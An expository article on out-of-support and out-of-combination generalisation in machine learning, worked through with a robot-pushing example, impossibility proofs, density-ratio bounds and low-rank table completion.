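# Out-of-support and out-of-combination generalisation: when learned predictors can and cannot be trusted on new inputs

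## Three ways test data can differ from training data

In machine learning and statistics, out-of-support and out-of-combination generalisation both involve applying a rule learned from examples to an input unlike any of them. An input is out of support if it lies in a region from which the training examples could never have come. For example, a robot trained on objects of up to one kilogram might be given a two-kilogram object. An input is out of combination if every part of it is familiar and only the pairing of the parts is new. For example, a robot that trained by pushing heavy objects short distances and light objects long distances might be asked to push a heavy object a long way. In both cases, the learned rule is not guaranteed to predict well unless one assumes something about the true rule.

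### Learning a function from examples

Supervised learning starts with a collection of inputs, each paired with its correct output. An engineer chooses a function approximator, a flexible model such as a neural network, and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are close to the correct ones. The resulting predictor returns an output for any input, including inputs that were not in the collection.

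Suppose a robot arm shoves objects across a table so that each one slides to a goal and stops. The input has two components, the object's mass and its distance to the goal, and the output is the energy of the shove. The training data include objects from 0.1 to 1 kilogram and goals from 10 to 60 centimetres away, but not every pairing. Light objects, up to 0.5 kilograms, went to goals at all distances, while heavier ones went only to near goals, up to 30 centimetres away. The example combines two tests from *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), in which simulated robots had to push an object to goals in a new direction and strike a ball whose mass lay outside the training range.

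How well the robot does depends on which pushes people ask of it. A probability distribution over inputs records how often each kind of push comes up. The training distribution governs the examples, and the test distribution governs the inputs on which the predictor will have to work. The risk of a predictor is its average error under one stated distribution:

$$R(h; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,\ell(h(x), h_\star(x))\,]$$

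Here $h$ is the predictor, $h_\star$ is the true function, $D$ is the distribution from which the input $x$ comes, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the predicted output moves away from the true one. The same predictor has one risk under the training distribution and usually a different one under the test distribution. Some invented figures for the robot, with the error in millijoules (mJ) of shove energy:

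| | Near goals | Far goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light objects | 50% of pushes, average error 10 mJ | 30% of pushes, average error 20 mJ | 80% |
| Heavy objects | 20% of pushes, average error 40 mJ | no pushes | 20% |
| All objects | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The training risk is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40, or 19 mJ.

The four inner cells give the joint distribution, the probability of each pairing of mass and distance. The totals at the edges give the two marginal distributions, one for mass alone and one for distance alone. An engineer who plotted the training masses and distances separately would see no gap in either plot, even though no training push sent a heavy object to a far goal. If the engineer had drawn mass and distance independently from these marginals, 6% of the pushes (20% of 30%) would have done so.

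### Support

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region to which it gives positive probability. This definition needs refining when inputs vary continuously, because the chance of drawing an object of exactly 0.4371 kilograms is zero. Chen and Xia (2026) give the standard version in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, where a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability. An object of 0.4371 kilograms is therefore in the robot's training support even if the robot never encountered one in training, because the support is a property of the distribution and the training examples are only a finite sample from it.

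On a chart of object mass against goal distance, the robot's training support is a rectangle missing the corner where heavy objects would be paired with far goals.

### The three cases

When the test and training distributions are the same, the only concern is whether there are enough training examples. Netanyahu and colleagues define three ways the distributions can differ. In all three, the true function $h_\star$ stays fixed and only the input distribution changes.

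In an in-support shift, test inputs come from the same region as training inputs but in different proportions. Suppose that in a warehouse, 80% of the robot's pushes move heavy objects to near goals, and each of the two light cells accounts for 10%. The risk then rises from 19 to 35 mJ. The engineer could have calculated this in advance by reweighting errors already on record. A limit on how much the proportions can change also limits how much the risk can grow.

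A test distribution is out of support when some region has positive probability under it but zero probability under the training distribution. A two-kilogram object lies in such a region, and so does a goal 90 centimetres away. The region can be small and unlikely. If only 1% of the warehouse's objects weigh two kilograms, its test distribution is still out of support. The region can also lie within the range of the training data. If the engineer had used no objects between 0.4 and 0.6 kilograms, a half-kilogram object would be out of support. In either case, the engineer has no measured error there to reweight.

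Out of combination is a special case of out of support. It presupposes that the input splits into components, here mass and distance. The test marginal of each component lies within the support of the matching training marginal, while the joint test distribution reaches pairings outside the joint training support. The robot meets this case when someone asks it to send a 0.8-kilogram object to a goal 50 centimetres away. (The wording of Netanyahu and colleagues is slightly looser: the joint test distribution "need not be" in the training support. Taken literally, that would let in cases where nothing is new, but they call the class a special case of out of support, which implies the strict reading.)

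| Test push | What is new | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kg to 20 cm, much more often than in training | only the frequency | in-support shift |
| 2 kg to 20 cm | the mass | out of support |
| 0.3 kg to 90 cm | the distance | out of support |
| 2 kg to 90 cm | the mass and the distance | out of support |
| 0.8 kg to 50 cm | only the pairing | out of combination, and therefore out of support |

An unseen pairing can still be unsafe even though it is a special case. The heavy-and-far cell of the error table has no training data, just as a new row for two-kilogram objects would have none. But training did include heavy objects and far goals separately, and if the true function combines weight and distance in a simple enough way, that data may determine the correct outputs for the empty cell.

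The definitions also don't distinguish between pairings the engineer has not yet tried and pairings that are impossible. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) gives a medical example of an impossible pairing. Total cholesterol depends on the sum of two of its constituents, LDL and HDL, so no patient can have high LDL and low total cholesterol. Each value is common on its own, and a predictor will still return an output for the impossible combination.

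### The same push under another description

A push can be described by a single number instead of by mass and distance. With constant friction, the energy a push needs is proportional to mass times distance, so an engineer who knows this could give the predictor that product as its only input. The training pushes cover every product from 1 to 30 kilogram-centimetres. Sending 0.6 kilograms to 40 centimetres was out of combination under the old description, but its product is 24, so it is now in support. Sending the two-kilogram object to 10 centimetres is also in support, because its product is 20. A push of 0.9 kilograms to 50 centimetres has a product of 45 and remains out of support, but it is no longer out of combination because the input has only one component.

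The gain comes from the friction law, since the robot and the table are the same throughout. If heavy objects tip over instead of sliding, the product no longer determines the right energy, and the new label "in support" gives no reason to trust the prediction.

Netanyahu and colleagues redescribe a test input as a training example plus the difference between the two, which requires less knowledge of the physics. A goal at 80 centimetres lies beyond any in the robot's training data. Described as "a 50-centimetre goal, plus 30 centimetres", it combines a familiar goal with a familiar difference, since many pairs of training goals lie 30 centimetres apart. Only the pairing is new, so the out-of-support test becomes an out-of-combination one. Whether the predictor then gets it right depends on the true function.

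The choice of components can also depend on how detailed a description the task needs, so the same environment can have different sets of base elements, as Duan, He and colleagues (2025) note in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*. They treat a traffic scene as a combination of base elements, such as cars and bikes, and colour as an attribute that does not matter to the driving decision. If training contained only red cars and blue bikes, a red bike would be an unseen combination if colour were a component, but nothing new if colour were a mere attribute. Their coverage rule is also more lenient than that of Netanyahu and colleagues, because an element seen in any one position in the description counts as seen in all of them.

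*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that there is never only one way to break a function into components, and that every function has at least a trivial breakdown. A claim that a test is "only" a new combination is therefore incomplete unless it names the components. The claim also applies to the inputs as described, and may not hold for what a sensor records. For example, if a robot works from camera images, a mass and a distance that are each familiar from training can still produce an unfamiliar image.

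### Where the terms come from

"Extrapolation" is the oldest of the neighbouring terms and the least precise. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, use it for predictions beyond the range of the data. They treat a new point as suspect if any single variable falls outside its range or if the combination of values is new. Statisticians have often drawn the boundary with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) attributes one such definition to King and Zeng (2006) and notes the drawback that the hull may contain large empty areas. For example, the hull of the robot's L-shaped support cuts diagonally across the missing corner, so 0.6 kilograms to 40 centimetres lies inside the hull and 0.9 kilograms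 to 50 centimetres lies outside, though both are out of combination.

Ecologists separated the two kinds of novelty before machine-learning researchers gave them their present names. They fit models of where a species lives to climate records and then project them onto other continents. *Predicting to new environments* (2012) warned that modellers tend to overlook combinations of climate variables that lie outside the sampled space even though each variable is within its sampled range. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, built a tool that distinguishes "novel univariate range" from "novel combinations". They tried it on an Australian shrub, *Acacia cyclops*, projected across the globe. Of the 10,785 points that passed the usual check, with every variable inside its range, 6,617 (61%) had correlations between variables unlike those in the reference data. Their measure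 is a statistical distance, so it flags unusual combinations as well as strictly unsupported ones, but the result still shows that checking each variable separately establishes little. A later study of deer habitat in Iran, *Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas*, calls the two kinds "strict" and "combinational" extrapolation.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) observes that standard training learns the average output on the training supports and has no prior reason to generalise beyond them. Netanyahu and colleagues then set "out-of-support" and "out-of-combination" side by side, and Duan and colleagues later used both terms, arguing that the out-of-combination problem is better defined. Usage has not settled. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, presents "out-of-support"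 as a new term, although Netanyahu and colleagues had used it three years earlier. Nzoyem applies it to points outside the range of the training set, which excludes gaps within that range.

"Combinatorial distribution shift" is close to a synonym for the out-of-combination case. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, use it for cases where training covers the marginals but not all the pairings in the test distribution. *Learning to Extrapolate*, which Gupta and Simchowitz also worked on, gives the example of a robot that handles objects with new combinations of mass, shape and size, and calls success under such a shift "combinatorial extrapolation". Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use "combinatorial extrapolation" for a harder case in which each training example has only one active variable, as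 when a laboratory has tested each drug alone and wants to predict the effect of two together. The training support in this case is an L whose arms are lines, while the L in the robot example has thick arms.

The term "compositional generalisation" comes from the study of language and thought. Wiedemer and colleagues trace it to the human ability to understand new combinations of known parts, and to Chomsky's phrase "infinite use of finite means". They formally require each component to have the same support in training and testing, whereas Netanyahu and colleagues require only that training cover what testing contains. If a component value is missing from training, Wiedemer and colleagues no longer call the problem compositional. They call it interpolation when the gap is in the middle of the range and extrapolation when it is at an end.

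Composition can also mean doing known things one after another. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) applies the idea of support to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. It distinguishes instructions that pretraining did not support from long tasks that a plan can break into supported steps. Duan and colleagues distinguish such sequences from out-of-combination inputs. A driver who avoids a tree and later waits for a pedestrian may stay within the training support, but training may never have included a situation that required both at once.

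## Proofs that nothing is guaranteed without assumptions, and what a bounded density ratio gives

The robot's training data do not determine how hard it should push a two-kilogram object, no matter how many pushes they contain. The proof uses two candidate functions and one line of algebra.

### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose a push takes 25 mJ per kilogram-centimetre (the figures are again invented). Pushing a two-kilogram object to a goal 20 centimetres away then takes 1,000 mJ. Suppose instead that any object over 1.5 kilograms dents the tabletop, which raises the energy for that push to 1,200 mJ. No training object weighed more than a kilogram, so the two laws agree on the whole training support.

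In general, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two functions that agree on the training support but take the values $h_1(x) = m - c$ and $h_2(x) = m + c$ at a test input $x$ outside it. For the robot, $m$ is 1,100 mJ and $c$ is 100 mJ. A learner is any procedure, deterministic or randomised, that turns a training set into a predictor.

1. The training inputs come from the same distribution whichever function is true, and both functions give them the same outputs. The training set therefore has the same distribution under both.
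2. The prediction $p$ at $x$ depends only on the training set and the learner's random choices, so $p$ also has the same distribution under both.
3. Whatever value $p$ takes, its two possible squared errors have an average of at least $c^2$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p-m+c)^2 + (p-m-c)^2\right] = (p-m)^2 + c^2 \ge c^2$$

4. This stays true after averaging over training sets and random choices. Under at least one of the two functions, then, the expected squared error is at least $c^2$.

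This lower bound does not depend on the number of training examples. Even after a million pushes of light objects, the robot's expected squared error is at least 10,000 mJ² under one of the two laws, equivalent to a constant error of 100 mJ. Predicting the midpoint gives exactly this expected squared error under both laws. Nothing so far limits $c$ either, so the bound can be arbitrarily large without some outside knowledge about the energy. If the two functions differ by $2c$ throughout a region with test probability $q$, the same steps give a test risk of at least $qc^2$ under one of them.

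The proof does not show that a learner will be wrong. A robot that keeps using the friction law is right if the table is firm, but its training data contain no evidence about whether the table is firm.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what machine learning can contribute to scientific discovery, constructs a suitable second function by adding a bump to the first. Take any function $f$ and any ball that does not touch the training support. Let $\phi$ be a smooth function that equals 1 at a point in the ball and 0 everywhere outside the ball. Then $f$ and $f + 2c\phi$ agree on the training support and differ by $2c$ at that point. The argument works for any set of candidate functions that contains both $f$ and $f + 2c\phi$, and large neural networks can at least approximate such bumps. Because the bump is smooth, knowing that the true function is smooth doesn't help without a bound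 on how fast it can change.

McCormick also proves a version for questions with distinct answers, such as whether the table will dent. Suppose two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data but imply different answers. Under both mechanisms, an estimator gives one answer with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$. Since it can't give both answers, $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$, and the smaller of the two is at most one half. The estimator is therefore wrong with probability at least one half under one of the mechanisms, at every sample size, so in the worst case it does no better than a coin toss.

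A different kind of data can help. In an example from the same paper, small neural networks predicted the offspring of a particular cross between round yellow and wrinkled green peas, for which Mendel's laws give each of four types a probability of 25%. When the training data neither included that kind of cross nor recorded the type of cross, the networks gave nearly half the probability to round yellow offspring. Adding both the missing cross and a record of cross type brought their average predictions for the four types to between 24% and 26%.

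Generalisation can also fail when the set of candidate functions is tiny. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, consider an infinite list of possible inputs and just three yes-or-no functions. At least two of the three must agree at every input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Training data drawn only from those inputs cannot distinguish the pair, even though the training distribution has infinite support. If the test distribution gives every input positive probability, there is a fixed error level that any learner exceeds with probability at least one half on one of the functions, whatever the sample size. They also prove that if the set of functions is finite and the training distribution reaches every input, one sample size is enough for all the functions.

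Their negative theorem assumes the least helpful training distribution, but engineers rarely face an adversary who chooses it. The same three functions might be easy to tell apart with a different training region, so a guarantee has to specify both the candidate functions and the training region.

### The fourth cell of a two-by-two table

The two-function argument applies equally to unseen combinations. Suppose the robot has data for three of these four pushes:

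| | 20 cm | 60 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 kg | 200 mJ | 600 mJ |
| 0.8 kg | 400 mJ | ? |

If doubling the mass always doubles the energy, the missing cell is 1,200 mJ. If the heavier object always needs 200 mJ more, it is 800 mJ. Both rules match the three known cells exactly, and so would a table with 5,000 mJ in the missing cell. If we consider only the multiplying and adding rules, $c$ is 200 mJ, and any learner has an expected squared error of at least 40,000 mJ² under one of them, even though every row and every column contains data. Netanyahu and colleagues warn that, without further assumptions, unseen combinations may be as hard as any other out-of-support input.

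An unseen combination of familiar values is easier to predict than an unseen value only under an assumption. If the energy is always the product of one number that depends on mass and another that depends on distance, the missing cell must be 600 × 400 / 200, or 1,200 mJ. The same assumption would not determine any value in a new row for two-kilogram objects with no data, because nothing fixes the number for a mass of two kilograms. The four-block condition of Netanyahu and colleagues extends this reasoning from single cells to distributions.

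### Knowing which test inputs will come

An engineer often knows the test inputs before anyone has measured the outputs. The warehouse, for example, could list the masses and distances of next month's pushes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether such a list and labelled training data are enough for a learner to predict the outputs accurately.

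They studied yes-or-no labels and three assumptions that researchers had used to justify applying a predictor to new data. The first is covariate shift, which means that the input distribution changes but the true function stays the same. The second is that the training and test inputs have similar distributions. The third is that some single predictor in the chosen class has low error on both the training and test data. They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other assumptions is not sufficient. Earlier work had shown that the second and third are sufficient together, even without covariate shift.

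An example with inputs on a fine grid between 0 and 1 shows why similar inputs are not enough. All training inputs fall on odd grid points and have the label 0, while all test inputs fall on even grid points. Any interval contains nearly the same share of the training inputs as of the test inputs, so by that measure a fine enough grid makes the two distributions as close as one likes. Two labelling rules can both give 0 on every odd point, while on the even points one always gives 0 and the other always gives 1.

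Each prediction on an even point is wrong under exactly one of these rules, so a predictor's two error rates add up to 1. For every possible sample, the error is therefore at least one half under at least one of the rules. So under at least one rule, the learner has an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. This holds however many labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs the learner has.

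Unlike the basic two-function argument, the theorem shows that knowing exactly where the test inputs lie does not help on its own, and neither does having training inputs close by, since almost every test point here lies between two training points. Labels that flip between neighbouring points are contrived for most physical quantities, but ruling them out requires an assumption about how fast the true function can change.

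Unlabelled test inputs become useful under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even then the total amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that data can be unlabelled test inputs, and the usual number of labelled examples is enough.

Some published error bounds appear to cover the out-of-support case because they include a term for how much the training rule and the test rule disagree. Chen and Xia point out that this term has no definite value when the supports differ. The training distribution fixes the training rule only on the training support, so its disagreement with the test rule outside that support can be anything, and no one can estimate it from data.

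### The density-ratio bound

A guarantee does exist when training covers the test region densely enough. The test distribution has a density ratio bounded by $\kappa$ if, for every event $A$,

$$D_{\text{test}}(A) \le \kappa\, D_{\text{train}}(A)$$

An event that never happens in training must then never happen in testing, so a finite $\kappa$ rules out the out-of-support case. Netanyahu and colleagues prove what they call a folklore result, which holds for any loss that is never negative:

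$$R(h; D_{\text{test}}) \le \kappa\, R(h; D_{\text{train}})$$

The proof is easiest when the inputs fall into finitely many cells $A_1, \dots, A_k$ and the predictor has a constant error $e_i$ in each:

$$R(h; D_{\text{test}}) = \sum_i e_i D_{\text{test}}(A_i) \le \kappa \sum_i e_i D_{\text{train}}(A_i) = \kappa\, R(h; D_{\text{train}})$$

The inequality applies the definition of $\kappa$ to each cell, and it needs every $e_i$ to be at least zero. For a general loss, one uses finer and finer cells whose constant errors approach the true loss from below. The inequality holds at every stage, and the monotone convergence theorem carries it over to the limit. (The last term of the chain printed in *Learning to Extrapolate* is missing its $\kappa$, a slip that does not affect the result.)

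In the warehouse example, pushes of heavy objects to near goals became four times as common, and all others became rarer. If the mix of pushes within each cell stays the same, $\kappa$ is 4, and the lemma limits the test risk to 4 × 19, or 76 mJ. The actual test risk was 35 mJ. The bound is this loose because it covers the case where all of the training error is in the cell that grew most.

Let the training inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and the test inputs uniform on [0.9, 1]. The test density is 10 where the training density is 1, so $\kappa$ is 10, and a training risk of 0.01 guarantees a test risk of at most 0.1. An example from Ben-David and colleagues shows that the factor of 10 can't be improved in general. The true label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The predictors are thresholds, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the training distribution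 is 0.7, which gets only the last tenth of the interval wrong. Its training error is therefore 0.1, but its test error is 1 because all the test inputs come from that last tenth.

An engineer who knows where the test inputs lie can fix this by giving more weight to the training examples in that tenth. The best cut-off then moves to 1 and the test error falls to zero. The same paper also changes the example so that the test labels in the last tenth are 0, while the training labels there stay at 1. Now the reweighted predictor is wrong on every test input and the original one is right on all of them, although the training data and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases. The lemma does not apply to the changed example because it requires the true function to be the same in training and testing.

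Now let the test inputs be uniform on [0, 1.1]. The interval from 1 to 1.1 has a test probability of 1/11 and a training probability of zero, so no finite $\kappa$ exists. One can still split the test risk into the part that training covers and the part that it doesn't. On [0, 1] the test density is 10/11 of the training density. If the loss can never exceed $B$, then

$$R(h; D_{\text{test}}) \le \tfrac{10}{11} R(h; D_{\text{train}}) + \tfrac{B}{11}$$

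More training data can shrink the first term but not the second. For yes-or-no labels, where $B$ is 1, Yang and colleagues similarly show that a predictor that fits every observed label has an error no greater than the test probability of the unobserved inputs.

The $B/11$ term is a worst case over predictors as well as functions, and a careful learner can do somewhat better. Suppose we know only that the outputs lie between $m - c$ and $m + c$. The largest possible squared error is then $B = 4c^2$. Always predicting $m$ outside the training support limits the error there to $c^2$, which reduces the extra term to $B/44$. By the two-function argument, no lower guarantee is possible. Either way, the term is small only because few test inputs fall beyond 1. It bounds an average over all test inputs and gives no reason to trust the prediction at 1.05. If every test input came from beyond 1, the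 $B/11$ term would become $B$, which already bounded the error before any training.

Two distributions with the same support can also lack a finite $\kappa$. If the training density on [0, 1] is $2x$ and the test density is uniform, the ratio is $1/(2x)$, which grows without limit near zero. Even a finite $\kappa$ can be too large to be useful. In a simulation by McCormick, one input variable was a copy of another plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. When the first variable is 0, a value of 3 for its copy is 20 standard deviations out, which is formally within the support but would never occur in practice. When McCormick varied the copy alone, the predictions of 22 models with nearly the same test error diverged markedly.

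In reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions bring reward, researchers call $\kappa$ the concentrability coefficient. Netanyahu and colleagues trace the idea to Munos and Szepesvári (2008). It matters when an engineer evaluates or trains a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) using records of an old one. The coefficient compares how often each situation-action pair occurs under the two policies. If the old policy never pushed hard and the new one does, the coefficient is infinite, and the records place no limit on how badly the hard pushes might go.

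### Assumptions that can replace coverage

Without coverage, a guarantee has to come from knowledge about the true function. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort such knowledge into three groups: a formula that holds everywhere, a property such as smoothness or periodicity that carries over from the support to the rest of the space, and an understanding of the underlying mechanism. Here is what some of these assumptions imply about $f(1.1)$ when training has revealed $f$ on [0, 1]:

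| Assumption | Value at 1.1 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ is a straight line | exactly $f(1)$ plus 0.1 times the slope | $f$ bends beyond 1 |
| the slope of $f$ is never steeper than $L$ | within $0.1L$ of $f(1)$ | $f$ becomes steeper beyond 1 |
| $f$ repeats with period 1 | exactly $f(0.1)$ | $f$ also has a trend |

**Linearity.** Assuming linearity allows the most extrapolation from the least data. Two noise-free points determine a line everywhere, however far away the test input is. With several input components, the training data must vary in enough directions. If mass and distance were always proportional in training, for example, their effects could not be separated. Noise also matters more far from the data, because an error in the estimated slope causes a prediction error that grows in proportion to the distance.

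A good fit inside the support does not show that the assumption holds outside it. Pfister and Bühlmann fitted straight lines to two simulated data sets, one from a linear function and one from a curved function. The typical errors within the data were almost identical, at 0.31 and 0.30, but only the line fitted to data from the linear function stayed close to the truth beyond the data.

The assumption can be weaker than full linearity. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) allows the function to be curved inside the support if it continues linearly outside it. Under the paper's other assumptions, prediction can then succeed even on test distributions arbitrarily far from the training distribution. In the odd-and-even example, the two distributions gave almost the same probability to every interval, but prediction failed. The distance between distributions is therefore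 a poor guide to whether prediction will succeed unless one also knows something about the function.

**A bound on slope** gives a range instead of an exact value, and the range widens with distance from the data. For test inputs uniform on [0, 1.1], predicting $f(1)$ everywhere beyond 1 gives an average squared error of at most $L^2/300$ there. The uncovered part therefore adds at most $L^2/3300$ to the test risk, instead of $B/11$. No learner can guarantee less, because $f$ could rise or fall at the full rate $L$ from 1 onwards, and the two-function argument applies to those two possibilities.

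The difficulty is choosing $L$. Pfister and Bühlmann take it from the data by assuming that the slope outside the support stays within the range it has inside. If the slope on [0, 1] varies between 1 and 3, then $f(1.1)$ lies between $f(1) + 0.1$ and $f(1) + 0.3$. They prove that predicting the midpoint of such a range minimises the worst-case error. If the slope is constant on the support, the range shrinks to a single value, and the method continues the straight line without assuming in advance that $f$ is linear. The same method works with higher derivatives. The dented table violates the assumption that the derivative stays within the range seen in the data.

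If the table is level and uniform, turning the goal around the robot by 90 degrees should turn the correct push by 90 degrees. A robot with this symmetry built in can train on goals in one direction and then push in any direction. Netanyahu and colleagues give the general form, in which transforming the input transforms the correct output in a known way. The benefit extends to all inputs that the symmetry can map back into the training support, but only those. For example, the robot can't use rotation to learn how to push two-kilogram objects. In many of these methods, the engineer must know the symmetry in advance. If the table slopes, the built-in rule makes the robot repeat the same mistake in every direction.

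*Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) compares engineering formulas with flexible learners for predicting cargo ships' fuel use. The standard formula, in which engine power rises with the cube of speed, overpredicted the fuel that ships reported for 2021 by 6.5% for dry bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships. Pure machine-learning models came within a few percent, but their predictions for dry bulk carriers barely changed when the researchers lowered the ships' speeds in the calculation. In an illustrative cost-benefit analysis, the benefits of slower sailing exceeded its costs under models with the formula's speed response, but not under models with a flat response.

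This is not a clean test of extrapolation, because Kasahara and colleagues found that extrapolation explained only a modest part of the flat response in their tree-based models. They also had no measurements of the same ships slowing down, so they used the formula's own speed response as the benchmark. They cite a study of tankers in which the cube law held near design speed, but fuel use was less sensitive to speed at the speeds ships usually sail.

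They also tried combining the two approaches by multiplying the formula's prediction by a learned correction that never receives speed, or anything calculated from it, as an input. The correction can therefore adjust the overall level but not the percentage effect of a change in speed. Using it at new speeds still requires the relation between the correction's inputs and fuel use not to change with speed, which, as they note, no one can verify outside the training data.

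## The proof for unseen combinations: the combinatorial density ratio

When every cell of a table is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, the table has rank one. Three cells of a two-by-two table then determine the fourth, as they did for the robot's pushes. A table with smaller numbers shows how fragile the answer can be:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
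| First row | 2 | 4 |
| Second row | 3 | ? |

The missing cell is the bottom-left cell times the top-right cell, divided by the top-left cell: 3 × 4 / 2, or 6.

If the top-left cell is 0.1 instead of 2, the missing cell becomes 4 × 3 / 0.1, or 120. The rule is still exact, but an error of 0.05 in the top-left cell now moves the answer to 80 or 240. In the original table, the same error would move the answer from 6 to only 5.85 or 6.15.

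Netanyahu and colleagues prove a theorem that extends both observations from single cells to probability distributions. If training covers three of the four blocks of combinations and the true function has low rank, a predictor of the same rank that is accurate on those three blocks is also accurate on the fourth. Its accuracy on the fourth block depends mostly on the top-left block.

### Filling in a larger table

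The rank of a table is the smallest number of rank-one tables that add up to it. The robot's friction law has rank one, because energy is mass times distance times a constant. Suppose the arm also uses 100 mJ to start each shove. The energy is then 25 × mass × distance + 100, which has rank two, since it adds two products: mass times a number that depends on distance, and 1 times 100. In millijoules:

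| | 20 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 kg | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.4 kg | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| 0.8 kg | 500 | 900 | ? |

The rank-one rule now gives two different answers. Starting from the 200 in the corner, it gives 500 × 400 / 200 = 1,000. Starting from the 500 in the middle, it gives 900 × 700 / 500 = 1,260.

The correct method uses a relation between whole columns. In both light rows, the third column is twice the second minus the first. The table has rank two and the light rows are not proportional to each other, so the heavy row is a linear combination of them and satisfies the same relation. The missing cell is therefore 2 × 900 − 500 = 1,300, which matches the value given by the energy formula.

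Shah, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*, prove the general rule. Split a table into four blocks, with $A$ at the top left, $B$ at the top right, $C$ at the bottom left and $D$ at the bottom right. If $A$ alone has the same rank as the whole table, then

$$D = C A^{\dagger} B$$

Here $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. When $A$ has an inverse, the two are the same, and otherwise the pseudoinverse undoes $A$ as far as possible. For the first table above, the formula is just 3 × ½ × 4. The proof has three steps:

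1. The top rows already contain as many independent rows as the whole table, so every bottom row is a combination of top rows. Some matrix $P$ therefore satisfies $C = PA$ and $D = PB$.
2. In the same way, every column of $B$ is a combination of columns of $A$. Multiplying by $AA^{\dagger}$ leaves such columns unchanged, so $AA^{\dagger}B = B$.
3. Putting these together, $D = PB = PAA^{\dagger}B = CA^{\dagger}B$.

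A rank-$r$ table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has only $r(m + n - r)$ free numbers. Two rows and two columns (396 cells) therefore determine all 10,000 cells of a rank-two table with 100 rows and 100 columns, provided the block where they cross also has rank two. Shah and colleagues used this in reinforcement learning, where the rows are situations, the columns are actions, and each cell is the long-run reward from taking that action in that situation. Their algorithm measures a few complete rows and columns and fills in the rest.

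The same pattern arises in policy studies. Suppose each row of a table is a region, each column is a year, and each entry is the outcome without a policy. Once some regions adopt the policy, their outcomes without it can't be observed, so the bottom-right block is empty. *Estimation of Linear Functionals in Multilayer Panels under Staggered Adoption* (2026) estimates this block by regressing the bottom-left block on the top-left one and applying the fitted coefficients to the top-right one. The regression in effect estimates the matrix $P$ from the proof. When regions adopt the policy at different times, the missing entries form a staircase. *Uniqueness of Low Rank Matrix Completion and Schur Complement* (2022) proves that, if the table's rank is known, the blocks at the corners of the staircase alone determine whether the completion is unique.

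### How errors grow

In the rank-two table, lowering the middle cell from 500 to 495 changes the value computed for the missing cell from 1,300 to 1,333. A 1% error in the middle cell therefore causes a 2.6% error in the missing one.

The error grows far more if the two light objects weigh nearly the same. If they weigh 0.38 and 0.4 kilograms, their rows are 290, 480, 670 and 300, 500, 700. The exact figures still give 1,300, but replacing 500 with 495 lowers the answer to 833. The two rows are so close to proportional that a small error greatly changes the apparent relation between the columns.

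The smallest singular value measures this weakness. For a square block, it is the smallest factor by which the block stretches any vector, and for a single cell it is the absolute value of its entry. It is zero when one row is an exact combination of the others. The top-left block's smallest singular value is about 14.6 with the original masses and about 1.2 with the nearly equal ones, although its entries are in the hundreds in both cases.

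Netanyahu and colleagues combine these ingredients in one bound. Let $M^\star$ be the true table, of rank $p$, and $\hat M$ a predicted table of rank at most $p$. The size $\|\cdot\|_F$ of a block is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that each of the three known blocks has a true size of at most $M$ and a prediction error of size at most $\epsilon$. Let $\sigma_p(M^\star_{11})$ be the $p$-th largest singular value of the true top-left block. If $\epsilon$ is at most half of it, then

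$$\|\hat M_{22} - M^\star_{22}\|_F \le 8\,\epsilon\,\frac{M^2}{\sigma_p(M^\star_{11})^2}$$

In the table with 2, 4 and 3, $M$ is 4 and the singular value is 2. If every known cell has an error of at most 0.05, the bound on the error in the missing cell is 1.6. The largest possible error is 0.33, which occurs when the predicted cells are 1.95, 4.05 and 3.05. If the top-left cell is 0.1 instead, the bound is 640 and the largest possible error is 127.

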